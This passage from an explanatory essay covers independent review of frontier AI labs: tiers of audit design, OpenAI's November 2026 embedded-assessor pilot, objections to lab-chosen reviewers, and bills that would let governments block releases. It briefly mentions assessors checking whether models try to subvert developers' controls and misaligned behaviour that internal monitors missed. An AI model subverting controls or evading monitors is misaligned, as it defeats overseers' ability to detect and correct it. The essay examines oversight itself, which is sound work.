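| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI evaluator | Accounting firm and several kinds of expert |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes, public documents | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also internal messages, system logs and tests of the models |
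| Method | Grade the framework as written | Turn key promises into specific checks | Turn promises into an extensive set of checks |
| Who sees the result | The public learns only that a review took place | The public gets the overall result; governments and major customers get a summary | The public gets a summary; governments and major customers get the details |
| If the company fails | No delay | Delay some actions until a few key areas comply | Delay some actions until more key areas comply |
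| Timing | When the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

The specific checks could have helped with GPT-5.3-Codex, because a reviewer would have had to settle what OpenAI's disputed rule on misalignment safeguards meant before testing whether the company had followed it. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers tell the company about any promise too vague to check. OpenAI would then have had to choose a meaning before it had a model waiting for release.

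Even in the comprehensive version, a lab could release several models between annual reviews. The authors consider reviews triggered by a planned release, which would work much better as an early check, but they expect companies to resist anything that might delay a launch. They also note that a company under pressure to release might make inadequate fixes just to pass.

Homewood and colleagues admit other weaknesses. A review costs money and takes up the time of managers, lawyers and staff, and smaller companies may be unable to afford it. A reviewer may wrongly clear a company and create false confidence. Employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management, but they may also hold back for fear of retaliation or of breaking a confidentiality agreement. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous interviews and clear instructions about what staff may share.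 They wrote this more than a year before OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact in a dispute over sensitive information.

### From "employee-like access" to the November pilot

After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September 2026. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that, under one principle, the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

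At the end of that month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. One of its four commitments is for companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means a company could ignore it without legal penalty. Koch and his co-authors, who campaign for AI whistleblowers, argue that under a voluntary system each company will share only what it wants to.

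OpenAI began its programme on 16 November with four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own monitors missed.
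- **Transluce**, which studies the behaviour of AI systems, has six weeks on site to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It sets out its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** is analysing the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

This is much earlier and deeper access than outsiders had to gpt-oss. METR can study saved copies of the model and records of its behaviour during training, when OpenAI can still change course. But the assessors are mostly examining alignment and monitoring, and OpenAI has not asked any of them to certify that a release complies with its framework.

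The reviewers also have much less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to report a broken rule quietly could hardly use that route.

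OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. He thought the pilot plausibly met the White House commitment that OpenAI cited, but not Altman's stronger promise, which OpenAI did not mention.

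### Objections to reviewers whom the lab lets in

**Labs choose their own reviewers.** A reviewer who is too critical may not be invited back, and a small organisation that takes a lab's money may depend heavily on that lab. Sometimes the ties are closer. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and he thinks Goodfire's part of the pilot looks like contract work. Goodfire turned the offer down, which he counts in its favour.

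A reviewer chosen by a lab can still criticise it in public, as METR has done, and reviewers have reputations to protect. OpenAI's rules for the pilot also cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. But outsiders cannot see which critics a lab decided not to invite. It would be better if someone other than management chose the reviewers, and Anthropic has moved in this direction by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the reviewers of its Risk Reports.

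**Confidentiality agreements limit what reviewers can say.** In its account of the gpt-oss review, METR originally compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft when discussing the missing criteria for High. OpenAI considers drafts confidential, so it asked METR to remove the comparison. METR did so and said its conclusions had not changed, but readers lost information about the one urgent request that OpenAI had not fully met. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post.

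Apollo negotiated better terms for the pilot. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes these "meta-transparency" rights as an essential part of the agreement.

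Those rights help readers judge a report, but an early check depends more on what happens before publication. A confidentiality agreement does not stop a reviewer from telling the lab about a missing safeguard. But if the lab decides to launch anyway, the reviewer may have to wait while the company uses its allotted time to fix the problem, and the public may learn of the warning only after release.

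**Reviewers get too little time.** Outside testers have had from less than a week to more than 20 business days with a model before release, and sometimes no access at all. These figures can make reviews look more thorough than they were. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* points out that a tester who gets access seven days before launch may not have seven days to work, and that the version tested may differ from the one released. Many labs do not disclose how long testers had.

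Labs reply that every extra week of testing delays a product. The pilot's approach can reduce that delay, because assessors who follow a model through training can do much of their work before launch is near. They would still need to check the final version and its safeguards, since a company can change either at the last moment.

**Giving reviewers more access creates more security risks.** Reviewers may learn how a lab trains its models or where its defences are weak, and could leak this information or lose it to hackers. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend vetting reviewers, limiting what each one can open, recording which files they read, and having them view the most sensitive material on the company's premises. OpenAI's assessors work in a secure environment on site.

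These precautions cannot remove the risk, but banks and defence companies accept it because outside auditors also find weaknesses, as METR did in its work on Anthropic's monitors. Security is a good reason to control how a reviewer sees the evidence for a safeguard, but a much weaker reason to withhold it.

### Who could stop a release

None of these reviewers can block a launch. In November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a law that would create that power. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for mandatory outside testing and evaluators inside frontier labs, and for government power to block risky training. It also called for labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain.

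Amodei's plan went further than a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's October report on the leaked text, the bill would have let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A reviewer who found a missing safeguard but could not show that disaster was imminent would have given officials little basis for blocking the model.

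Members of Congress have put forward three broader proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* in December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how a problem would reach the regulator:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards, so officials might have to argue about danger without a clear rule to cite.
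- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a lab to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

Schiff's approach would help most when a reviewer or employee discovers a broken safeguard three days before a launch, because they could take the evidence to officials who had not yet approved the release. It would help less if the officials had approved the release weeks earlier, unless they could withdraw their approval.

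Evaluators inside the company would be more likely to find the problem, and government evaluators would not depend on the lab to invite them back. But the evaluators would need enough expertise to understand what they saw, and staff would need permission to talk to them. None of the three proposals had become law by 4 December, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.
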